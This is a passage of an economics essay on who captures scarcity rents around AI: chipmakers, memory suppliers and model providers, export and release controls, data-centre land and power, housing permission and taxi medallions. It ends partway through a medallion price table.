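High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and advanced packaging joins the two. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light. SK hynix's gross margin must be above 80%, because operating profit also subtracts further costs such as research.

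Most of Nvidia's gross margin is rent, though part of it pays for research and gives investors an ordinary return. In the latest quarter, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, operating expenses of only $9.2 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion. It owns few factories, so it needs little of this income to repay investment in plant. Some of the income does reward an early risk, as profits from a successful drug do. Nvidia launched CUDA, the software that most AI programmers learned to use with its chips, in 2007, long before AI was a large market.

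TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, has to build the factories. In the third quarter, it had an operating margin of 58.7% on revenue of $46.7 billion (Park, 2026, *TSMC's third-quarter net profit rises 68.7%*), or about $27 billion in operating profit. Even if TSMC's plant were worth $200 billion and investors wanted a 10% annual return on it, they would need only $5 billion a quarter.

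Cloud companies' profits vary more. Amazon earns a good profit on its cloud business, but CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out Nvidia's chips, lost more than $700 million in the first nine months of 2025. Part of the reason may be that the price CoreWeave paid for the chips already reflected their scarcity.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received from customers, partly on developing its next models, and investors covered the difference. Some of the profit at Nvidia and TSMC thus comes from investors' bets on future AI revenue, and it would shrink if they stopped investing.

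### Why the sole supplier earns less

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally between two firms scores 5,000. US competition authorities call a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated. The index is about 1,150 for the use of AI models, 1,410 for cloud computing, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging.

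Concentration rises towards the start of the supply chain, but profit margins do not. ASML has no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, yet it keeps a smaller share of its revenue as profit than Nvidia, TSMC or SK hynix. Its machines are expensive to build and use costly parts from other specialists. It sells them to only about five chipmakers, which can bargain hard and whose business it needs for decades. Three of them, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought shares in ASML in 2012 and helped pay to develop the technology.

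Akimitsu argues that losing all access to a scarce input is a greater danger than paying more for it. A small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of total cost. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a tiny part of the cost of a computer. If it made up 0.01%, a tenfold price rise would add only 0.09%. But China refines about 99% of the world's supply, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States, though it later suspended the ban. A company that cannot get any gallium cannot make chips that need it, even if they need very little. The ore is common, so other countries could build refineries, but that takes years.

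Akimitsu's argument works for gallium but less well for memory, which is a large part of the cost of many devices. If memory made up 15% of the cost of a phone and its price tripled, the phone would cost 30% more to make.

### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centres' supply agreements and committed orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14%. It also expects sales of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, which would most affect people who can afford only the cheapest phones. The loss of cheap phones raises the average price even if other phones cost the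 same as before, so the price of any particular phone may have risen by less than 29%.

Phone makers and AI companies compete for memory because the same manufacturers make memory for both, often in the same factories. The high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per unit of storage as ordinary memory, so when a manufacturer switches a production line to it, phone makers lose more memory than AI companies gain.

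Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix's third-quarter revenue was 328% higher than a year earlier and its operating profit was $62.8 billion. The company plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for the year. A 2025 agreement with its unions also sets aside 10% of operating profit for workers' bonuses, which would come to more than $6 billion for that quarter.

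Memory makers have had booms before, though none as large. These are SK hynix's operating margins:

| Period | Operating margin |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 52% |
| 2019 | 10% |
| 2023 | −24% |
| 2025 | 49% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 80% |

Memory chips go through cycles of shortage and glut because factories take two or three years to build. When prices are high, every manufacturer starts building, and the new plants open at about the same time. By then the companies have paid for them, so they keep producing as long as the price covers the marginal cost. Ordinary memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so the price can fall far below the level needed to recover the cost of the factories. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt this way in 2009, and Japan's Elpida did in 2012.

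Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) argue in the opinion article *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* that when companies can produce almost for free, the lasting margin goes to whoever owns the scarce input. The 2026 figures fit this, but memory was just as necessary in 2023, when SK hynix lost 24 cents on every dollar of sales. An essential input earns rent only while demand exceeds what its makers can supply, or while they avoid undercutting one another.

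SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 because memory is becoming harder to make and factories take a long time to build (Park, 2026, *SK hynix's quarterly revenue passes 100 trillion won*). It has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 large customers, usually under five-year contracts that keep the price within an agreed range. It is about to open a new plant and plans to invest much more in 2027.

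These contracts may soften the next slump, although customers whose own sales collapse will probably try to renegotiate. SK hynix has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers will sign sooner if they believe the prediction. The more lasting problem is that only SK hynix, Samsung and the US company Micron make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale, and three sellers can restrain output more easily than many could. In 2005 Samsung and the company now called SK hynix paid US fines of $300 million and $185 million for fixing memory prices a few years earlier. A new factory would relieve the shortage, but it would add a competitor only if it belonged to a newcomer such as China's CXMT.

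ASML's position is harder to challenge. It and its partners spent about two decades working on extreme-ultraviolet light before chipmakers could use it in mass production in 2019, so even a well-funded rival would face years of work. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

Nvidia falls somewhere between the two. Google, Amazon and AMD already make competing chips, but they need capacity at TSMC and memory from the same three companies. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter puts its direct costs at about $37 billion, so the commitments would cover more than two and a half years of costs at that rate. They secure parts that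 a competitor might otherwise have bought, but could leave Nvidia with unwanted stock if demand fell. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72%, which may mean that suppliers such as the memory makers are taking a larger share.

### Renting a chip by the hour

Rental prices are a better guide to scarcity than the number of chips, because they show how much users will pay for another hour of computing. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023. By October 2025 a one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour. The price then rose to about $2.35 by March 2026, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

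Suppose an H100 costs $30,000 and its owner rents it out 80% of the time. Before electricity and building costs, the owner recovers the purchase price in about six months at $8 an hour, or two and a half years at $1.70. Early owners therefore collected a large scarcity rent, which mostly disappeared as Nvidia shipped more chips. Nvidia kept its own margin by selling newer chips.

An old chip normally loses value as better ones arrive, so the rise in 2026 suggests that users again wanted more computing than data centres could provide. In Song's model, owners of compute earn rent when there is such a shortage. More chips may not end the shortage if data centres lack electricity or sites.

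### How fast model prices fall

The companies that rent this hardware sell their models in a much more competitive market. They usually charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. *The AI Price War* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI launched cheap models a day apart in July 2026, aiming at customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still dominated the market. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million tokens a customer sent, and xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5, according to *SpaceXAI and Meta Just Declared War on AI Margins* (Artificial Intelligence Newswire).

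Estimates of how fast AI model prices have fallen depend on what they hold constant. State of AI's *The Frontier Labs Are Selling You Inventory and Calling It a Moat* (2026) says the price of leading models fell 99% in three years, or by a factor of four to five a year. The research group Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match a given test score, and found that the price fell by a median factor of 50 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of only five to ten a year. Customers may still spend more in total, because an AI agent can use millions of tokens on a single task.

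Open-weight models also push prices down. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable chips can run it, and competition drives the price towards the cost of computing. According to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests and cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude. Akimitsu notes that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. They are probably less popular elsewhere, because OpenRouter attracts people who shop around.

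The best open-weight models remain several months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Open-weight models limit what a company can charge for abilities that were new half a year ago, but not for the newest ones. A customer looking for software flaws before attackers find them may pay a great deal to have the newest abilities a few months earlier.

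*Up the Stack* argues that competition will push the price of running a model towards marginal cost, because leading models are similar and customers can easily switch. It also warns that AI companies may avoid this by building products that businesses cannot easily leave. An AI agent that has learned a firm's procedures and can access all its files would be harder to replace than a model that answers single questions. The firm would find it hard to leave, much as Adobe's customers did.

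### Korinek and Vipra on scale

The market may also pass through a period of cheap models before it becomes concentrated. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) note that a laboratory spends heavily on training a model before its first sale, then serves each customer at a low cost. The more customers it has, the less each must contribute to the cost of training. One model can also write code, edit text and plan holidays, so a single training run serves many markets. Large companies have further advantages because they can afford the chips, own data from search engines and social networks, and attract researchers who want plenty of computing power.

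The number of companies that can survive depends on whether training costs or sales grow faster. Suppose the market earns $10 billion a year above the cost of running models, and keeping up with the leaders costs each company $1 billion a year. The market can then support ten companies. Spending on computing for leading models has roughly tripled every year. If the cost of keeping up also triples every year while the market's earnings double, then after three years the market earns $80 billion, keeping up costs each company $27 billion, and the market can support only two companies.

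Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, which lost money for years until a few survivors could raise prices. They also describe an effect specific to AI, in which a laboratory with a better model can use it to write code and do research for the next one, and so pull further ahead. This effect has probably grown since 2024, because AI agents can now complete much longer programming tasks.

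Their evidence from 2024 nevertheless shows fierce competition. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but 16 laboratories had surpassed the original version by November 2024. When users compared answers, they preferred OpenAI's best model to that of the fourth-placed laboratory only 57.7% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

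Low prices are not conclusive evidence against Korinek and Vipra's worry, because companies also sell cheaply when each hopes to outlast the others. The speed with which newcomers catch up is stronger evidence. If xAI could catch up in 17 months, a survivor that raised its prices would soon attract another challenger. But xAI's founder was one of the richest people in the world, and a newcomer today would have to spend far more and wait for chips and memory that others have already reserved. Competition among existing laboratories therefore looks secure for now, though the prospects for new ones are much less certain.

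Cloud companies can also influence who competes. In 2024 OpenAI had to buy its cloud services from Microsoft, which was developing its own models. Korinek and Vipra feared that Microsoft could use its position as sole supplier to hold OpenAI back. The exclusive arrangement did not last, and OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, Amazon and others. Korinek and Vipra also note that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, putting their competitors at a disadvantage.

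### Who may use the chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese laboratories could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

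The American government's main reason for the controls is that advanced AI could help China's armed forces and hackers. The controls also reduce competition. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Users everywhere would then wait longer for cheap alternatives to American models. In the long run the controls may instead increase competition, since they give Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a large home market where Nvidia is not much of a rival.

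Governments can also charge for permission to sell. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell a fairly advanced chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue. That would have given the Treasury part of the rent that the restriction helped to create. However, Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no revenue from selling AI processors to Chinese data centres.

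### Permission to release a model

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. By its own terms, the order did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the United States now licenses models in practice.

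The security concern is serious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra attack its hardest simulated company network. Both broke in on every completed run, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, a government has good reason to examine such a model before criminals can use it, especially if it is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published.

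Advance testing need not reduce competition much if it takes place while a company is already preparing its launch. If it delays the launch by 30 days, a laboratory with a six-month lead over open-weight models loses a sixth of that lead, and existing products face their next competitor a month later. Large companies can afford staff to deal with officials, while a small one may not know what the officials want. Secrecy adds to that disadvantage, and according to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information on the framework. An official who can refuse a release without giving reasons could protect a favoured company, even though an approval system does not by itself limit the number of models on sale.

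### Bans on learning from a rival's model

A laboratory can also train a cheap model to imitate the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. This saves the laboratory much of the cost of discovering how to get good answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that copied models may lack safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic's ban on such copying covers every competing model, including one with better safeguards than Claude.

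The ban is also weaker than a patent or a copyright. A model's answers, like its code, probably have no copyright, so the AI company relies mainly on its contract with the customer, which doesn't bind someone who finds the same answers on a public website. In practice, AI companies depend on spotting and closing suspicious accounts, which is difficult when a distiller can spread its questions over thousands of users.

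AI companies have the same interest here as Thomson Reuters had when it refused to license its headnotes to Ross. They defend their own training on books, news and music as fair use, yet forbid others to train competing models on what they sell. They can reply that a distiller copies a product in order to replace it, whereas a chatbot does not replace a novel. This argument is less convincing for news articles and legal summaries, where a chatbot's answer may be all the reader wanted. If the bans work, customers will pay more for the newest abilities, and AI companies will have more reason to fund research that others could otherwise copy within months.

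## Land for homes and sites for data centres

Manufacturers can end a shortage of memory chips by building more factories, but nobody can make more land in the middle of a city. AI and robots may make homes there cheaper to build. Whether buyers pay less depends on how much of a home's price is for the building, and on who decides how many homes the land may hold.

### Ricardo's three plots

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), defined rent as what a farmer pays a landlord for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". A tenant will pay more for a farm with barns and drains than for an equally fertile one without them, but Ricardo counted the extra as a return on the money spent on those improvements.

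Suppose that, with the same labour and equipment, plot A yields 100 bushels of wheat a year, plot B yields 80 and plot C yields 60. People need 240 bushels, so farmers have to use all three. The price of wheat must be just high enough to make C worth farming, and C earns no rent. A farmer would offer as much as 20 bushels a year in rent for B, and as much as 40 for A, rather than farm C. Competition among farmers pushes the rents up to those amounts, for a total of 60 bushels. In Ricardo's view, then, high rents result from expensive wheat rather than cause it.

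Suppose robots double the yield of every plot and people still need 240 bushels. Plot A supplies 200 and a quarter of plot B supplies the other 40. Plot C goes out of use, and B earns no rent because part of it lies idle. A earns the difference between its yield of 200 and B's full yield of 160, so total rent falls from 60 bushels to 40, and each bushel is also cheaper. The same thing happened to the owners of compute in Song's model when buyers wanted only 100 units of the automated good.

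In a city, differences in land rent depend on travel rather than crop yields. A household will pay up to $500 a month more for a flat that saves it $500 a month in fares and time. Self-driving cars could therefore reduce the rent on central land by making long journeys cheaper or less tiring. But households tend to want more space as they get richer, whereas the demand for bread in Ricardo's account was limited.

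### Location and permission

A plot's location is fixed, but a government decides what its owner may build there. Suppose the rules allow one house, which would cost $300,000 to build and sell for $600,000. A builder would pay up to $300,000 for the land. If the government instead allowed four flats, each costing $250,000 to build and selling for $450,000, the builder would pay up to $800,000. The location is the same, so the extra $500,000 is the value of the permission. If every plot in the city received the same permission, flats would sell for less and the permission would be worth less.

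In 2021, the economists Joseph Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel estimated the value of the right to build a home. They compared what builders paid for land with that right to what homeowners paid for a little extra garden in the same location, which carries no right to another home. Around San Francisco, the difference was about $400,000 for a quarter of an acre.

### What buyers of homes pay for

Rising land prices explain about 80% of the increase in inflation-adjusted house prices since the Second World War, according to *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017), which covers 14 advanced economies going back to 1870. House prices stayed roughly constant after inflation until the middle of the twentieth century, then rose strongly. One likely reason for the early stability is that railways, trams and cars kept bringing new land within reach of cities. Land prices reflect both location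 and permission to build, however, so we cannot tell from the 80% figure how much of the increase is artificial.

In *America's Housing Supply Problem* (2025), Glaeser and Gyourko try to isolate the effect of rules by comparing the price of a home with what it would cost to supply one where building is easy. They start with the construction cost of an average-quality house of 2,000 square feet, assume that land makes up 20% of the combined cost of land and building, and add 17% for the builder's profit. If construction costs $250,000, land brings the total to $312,500 and profit brings it to about $366,000, so construction is 68% of the price.

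They count the census tracts (small neighbourhoods) where the median home costs at least 20% more than the estimate. In 1970, these made up less than 7% of tracts in each of the six metropolitan areas they examine most closely.

| Metropolitan area | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 40% | 93% |
| Miami | 21% | 41% |
| Atlanta | 25% | 32% |
| Phoenix | 9% | 30% |
| Dallas | 11% | 24% |
| Detroit | 8% | 3% |

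In most of Detroit, homes sell for less than it would cost to build them. *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2018) explains that houses last a long time, so when people leave a city, the homes remain and their prices drop.

A shortage of land is a poor explanation for the change in Phoenix, where open desert surrounds the city and the median tract has fewer than 3.5 homes per acre. Glaeser and Gyourko think tighter land-use rules are the most natural explanation, though they do not test this directly. Real construction costs have also risen by about 25% since the mid-2000s, but home prices in Los Angeles, Miami, Phoenix and Dallas have risen much more.

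The Australian economist Cameron Murray rejects the method in Fresh Economic Thinking's *Ed Glaeser* because it treats every unregulated home in every city as a detached house selling for 1.4625 times its construction cost. A house near the centre of a popular city would cost more than that even without rules, for the reason Ricardo gave. Murray is right that natural scarcity explains some of the gap. Flats offer a better test, because adding a floor to a tower uses no extra land. In 2005 Glaeser, Gyourko and Raven Saks found that flats in Manhattan sold for about twice the cost of building the same space on an extra floor. If builders had been free to add floors, competition should have narrowed that gap.

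### Halving the cost of a house in Los Angeles

Suppose a home in Los Angeles sells for $900,000 and the house itself costs $250,000 to build, or about $292,000 after the builder adds 17%. The other $608,000 pays for land and permission to build. If robots halve the construction cost, the builder saves about $146,000.

| Home | Price before | Price after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with cheap land and easy permission | $366,000 | $219,000 | −40% |
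| Los Angeles, if site prices do not change | $900,000 | $754,000 | −16% |
| Los Angeles, if the number of homes is fixed | $900,000 | $900,000 | None |

The third row shows the capped market from the worked example. The same number of households compete for the same number of homes, so they bid as much as before. Builders compete for sites, and the whole $146,000 goes to the landowner.

Los Angeles is closer to the third row than to the second. Its housing stock grew by about 0.3% a year between 2020 and 2023, and at that rate a 10% increase would take more than 30 years. Glaeser and Gyourko find that, among the American cities that grew fastest before 2000, 10% more homes were associated with prices about 4% lower. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that robots would have to build a great many homes to lower prices noticeably.

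Land-use rules may also limit how far construction costs can fall. Glaeser and Gyourko cite work suggesting that construction has become no more productive partly because projects and firms are so small, which may be a result of restrictions on land. A factory that mass-produces walls needs large orders, which builders cannot place in a city that approves six houses at a time.

### Auckland allows more homes

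In November 2016 Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, began allowing denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land. Owners of most of that land had been allowed to build only detached houses. They could now build terraces and, near centres and stations, apartment blocks of five or more storeys. The number of homes permitted each year rose from about 10,000 in 2016 to more than 21,000 in 2022, and townhouses accounted for much of the growth.

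Because the city left the rules unchanged on the remaining quarter, economists could compare the two areas. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips estimated in 2023 that the reform led to nearly 22,000 extra permits in five years, equal to about 4% of the city's homes. Some builders may have moved their projects from the unchanged area to the reformed one, which would make the reform look more effective than it was. Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips calculated that this could explain their result only if building in the unchanged area would otherwise have grown at more than four times its earlier trend.

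Murray and another economist, Tim Helm, reply that extending a straight line from the years after the financial crisis is a bad way to estimate what would have happened without the reform. Permits had already risen from under 4,000 in 2011, so the boom might have continued anyway. Defenders of the reform point out that the city had let some developers use a draft of the looser rules from 2013, which may explain part of the earlier rise. Nearly all of the later growth was also on land where the rules had changed, and much of it was of a kind the old rules had prevented. So the reform probably increased building, but by how much is uncertain.

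The evidence on what tenants pay is weaker. Greenaway-McGrevy compared Auckland with a weighted mix of other New Zealand towns whose rents had previously followed a similar path. Six years after the reform, rents for three-bedroom homes in Auckland were a quarter to a third lower than in the mix, though they had still risen. A 4% increase in homes seems too small to produce so large a gap by itself. The pandemic border closure probably contributed, since Auckland depends more on immigration than most of the country, and rents in many smaller towns rose unusually fast.

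Landowners who have permission to build homes do not have to build them. Murray argues that they release homes only as fast as they can sell them without lowering the price. Permits in Auckland also fell to about 14,000 in 2024, after interest rates rose. Even before any building began, owners of houses on large plots with room for more homes gained from the reform, because it raised the value of their houses relative to those on plots that were already full.

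### From 516 houses to a data centre

Permission to build can be worth far more when the buyer wants a data centre. Northern Virginia, near Washington, has more data-centre capacity than any other market in the world, and less than 1% of the space is vacant, according to CoStar News' *Amazon buys $700 million site in Virginia as data center demand surges* (2025).

The builder Stanley Martin Homes spent $51.3 million on 270 acres in Prince William County, or about $190,000 an acre, and planned 516 houses there. In November 2023 the county rezoned the land to allow data centres. Neighbours fought the decision in court for two years and lost. In October 2025 Amazon bought 188 of the acres for $700 million, or $3.7 million an acre, almost 20 times what the builder had paid per acre. The Real Deal's *Amazon drops historic sum on Virginia data center site* (2025) puts the seller's gain at 1,272%,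 but that compares the cost of the whole site with the price of 70% of it.

Part of that increase came from growth in demand for AI while the case was in court. But Amazon could not have used the land for a data centre without the county's vote. At Amazon's price, the land for each of the 516 houses would have cost about $1.9 million. *Data centers are pricing home builders off America's land* (Once, 2026) reports that such deals are shutting home builders out of important markets. According to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Data Center Developer Offers Ashburn Homeowners $4.4 Million Per Acre*, one developer offered the owners of about 150 homes in Ashburn $4.4 million an acre for their 130-acre neighbourhood, or about $3.8 million a home.

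Prices vary widely from place to place. The figures below come from CoStar News, Ma's *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (2026), Cornfield's *Blue Owl Buys 71 Acres in Virginia to Build Another Data Center* (2026), and Fairfax County's *County Approves Sale of Land on Stonecroft Boulevard* (2026).

| Site | Price per acre |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania farm (owner refused) | $60,000 |
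| Culpeper, Virginia | $935,000 |
| Bristow, Virginia (Amazon) | $3.7 million |
| Fairfax County, Virginia | $4.0 million |
| Leesburg, Virginia | $6.3 million |

The seller in Leesburg received $615 million for 97 acres it had assembled for $57 million a few years earlier. In Fairfax the county was the seller, so the public received the gain. A county with no land to sell would have to collect such a gain through taxes, such as a land value tax.

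Asking prices are a poor guide to what buyers will pay. Lewis (2026) reports in *Virginia farm worth $2M listed at $50M* that the owners of a Woodbridge farm valued at $2 million asked for $50 million, and that their agent later planned to lower the price.

Data-centre companies can outbid almost anyone for land because it is a small part of their costs. In November 2026 a 54-megawatt data centre in Gainesville, Virginia, sold for $780 million, or about $14 million a megawatt (Cornfield, 2026, *Blue Owl Acquires Northern Virginia Data Center for $780M*). If an acre can support three megawatts, land at the Leesburg price adds about $2 million a megawatt, and the AI chips may add another $30 million a megawatt. Doubling the land price would raise the total cost by about 5%.

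### Waiting for electricity

A data centre with permission to build still needs a power connection. In August 2022 Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia, told data-centre companies that it could not expand its transmission lines in Loudoun County fast enough for some new projects, according to GlobeSt's *Restrictions Placed on New Data Centers in Virginia* (2022). By 2024 Dominion was warning that the largest new projects might wait up to seven years for a connection.

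Utilities generally charge for a connection based on its cost, not on what the highest bidder would pay. The owner of a site that already has a connection can therefore charge a premium for sparing the buyer years of waiting. An AI company may pay a lot to avoid that wait, because its chips lose value as better ones arrive.

Bitcoin miners have been among the main beneficiaries because they had secured large power supplies before AI companies needed them. The American miner Core Scientific came out of bankruptcy in January 2024. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, offered about $1 billion for it that June and about $9 billion in July 2025. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the second offer as too low. By then Core Scientific also had long contracts to host CoreWeave's chips, which it had won largely because its sites had power.

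Companies can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Elon Musk's xAI did this in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines, and local groups have fought the air pollution from them. Building more power lines and power stations would shorten the queue for everyone, but it takes years and somebody has to pay for it.

### Voters and their reasons

Local governments in Virginia have become more reluctant to approve data centres. In March 2025 Loudoun County voted 7–2 to end automatic permission for them in areas zoned for that use, but exempted most applications it had already received (Data Center Dynamics, *Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, axe by-right data centers*). In July 2026 Prince William County unanimously refused a plan for data centres on nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*,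 2026). In November Loudoun paused all approvals, though reports differ on whether the pause is for 12 months (Cornfield, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026) or 10 (Yurrita, *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, 2026).

The opposition reaches well beyond Virginia. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures on data centres, decided by voters in 10 states on 3 November 2026. All but one went against the industry. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 of them in Ohio, where some towns banned all data centres and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Several measures in other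 states were only advisory. The one result that didn't go against the industry was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data-centre development. Their main complaints were about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and many also objected to noise and the loss of land. The price of a site usually leaves out these costs because the buyer pays the landowner and not the neighbours.

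- Bills. The independent monitor of PJM, the power grid that serves Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, estimated that data centres added $9.3 billion to what customers paid to secure enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each person in the area, although businesses pay part of it.
- Water. American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Public water systems supply more than twice that in a day, so the national total is small, but one large site can still strain a town's supply in a dry summer. The figure also leaves out water used by power stations.
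- Pollution. Gas turbines and diesel generators affect the people who live nearby. Mahoney reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and that Black-led groups in Memphis were among the first to organise against them.

Trapnell lists jobs, investment and property tax among the benefits to host communities. The tax can be large enough to pay for schools or to lower the rates residents pay. Most of the jobs are in construction and end when the building opens.

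Refusing a data centre does more good than harm if the cost to its neighbours exceeds the value it would add to the site. Suppose a site is worth $100 million more as a data centre than as farmland. If higher bills, noise and pollution would cost the neighbours $30 million, a ban loses $70 million of value overall, and the developer could have compensated them and still profited. If the cost to neighbours would be $130 million, the ban leaves people better off by $30 million overall. Residents seldom receive compensation, so they have good reason to vote no even in the first case.

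A ban on new data centres also protects the owners of existing ones from competition. In June 2026 Blackstone agreed to sell its stakes in three fully leased data centres in northern Virginia for $3.5 billion (Walter-Warner, 2026, *Blackstone scores $3.5B in sale of NoVa data center stakes*). Owners of such buildings can charge more if nobody may build a competitor nearby, while a farmer who had hoped to sell land to a developer loses the chance. One town's refusal has little effect on the wider market because developers can build elsewhere, but that becomes harder as more places refuse. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause the largest data centres, according to S&P Global.

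Regulators can address some of the problems data centres cause without banning them. Since 2025 the utility AEP Ohio has required large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. This makes households less likely to pay for power lines that nobody needs. After the rule took effect, connection requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had been holding places in the queue for projects they might never build. But the rule doesn't address noise, water or turbines, and a year later Ohio had more measures against data centres on its ballots than any other state.

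## Taxi medallions, robotaxi permits and professional licences

Governments limit who may do certain kinds of work as well as what owners may build. New York City has restricted the number of yellow taxis since 1937. Each taxi needs a permit called a medallion, and only cars with one may pick up passengers who hail them from the street. The city charged $10 for the first medallions, and owners could resell them. Medallions cost more than $1 million at their peak and about $100,000 in October 2026.

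### How a taxi permit came to cost a million dollars

The number of medallions stayed at about 11,800 for half a century. From 1996 the city sold more, and the total is now about 13,600. Most drivers did not own one. Around 2013, city rules let a taxi fleet charge a driver $105 to $129 for a 12-hour shift, so a driver who took $300 in fares paid the fleet 35% to 43% of that.

That fee also covered the car and its insurance. Suppose an owner collected $80,000 a year from two shifts a day and spent half of it on the car, insurance and repairs. The other $40,000 was scarcity rent. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year would pay $500,000 for that income. If he expects the rent to grow by 4% a year, he will pay twice as much, because growth supplies half of his return:

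Price = yearly rent ÷ (required return − expected growth) = $40,000 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04) = $1,000,000

A fare increase is capitalised into the medallion's price, so it mainly benefits whoever owns the medallion at the time. New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission attributed part of the rise in medallion prices during the 2000s to fare increases, according to Business Insider's *New numbers show just how much New York's taxi cab owners have*.

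The prices below for 2002 come from the blogger Donnelly, and those for 2010 and 2013 come from Blint-Welsh's *Yellow Taxis Are Declining, but It’s More Complicated Than You Think*. CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* is the source for 2017. The other prices come from VI Consortium's *As Uber Continues To See Rapid Growth, Taxi Medallion Price Plummets* (2014) and Nessen and Khalifeh's *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (2026).

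| Date | Price of a medallion |
|---|---|
| 2002 | About $200,000 |
| 2010 | $675,000 (one sale) |
| 2013 | $1.3 million (one sale) |
| October 2014 | $872,000 (average, individual owners) |
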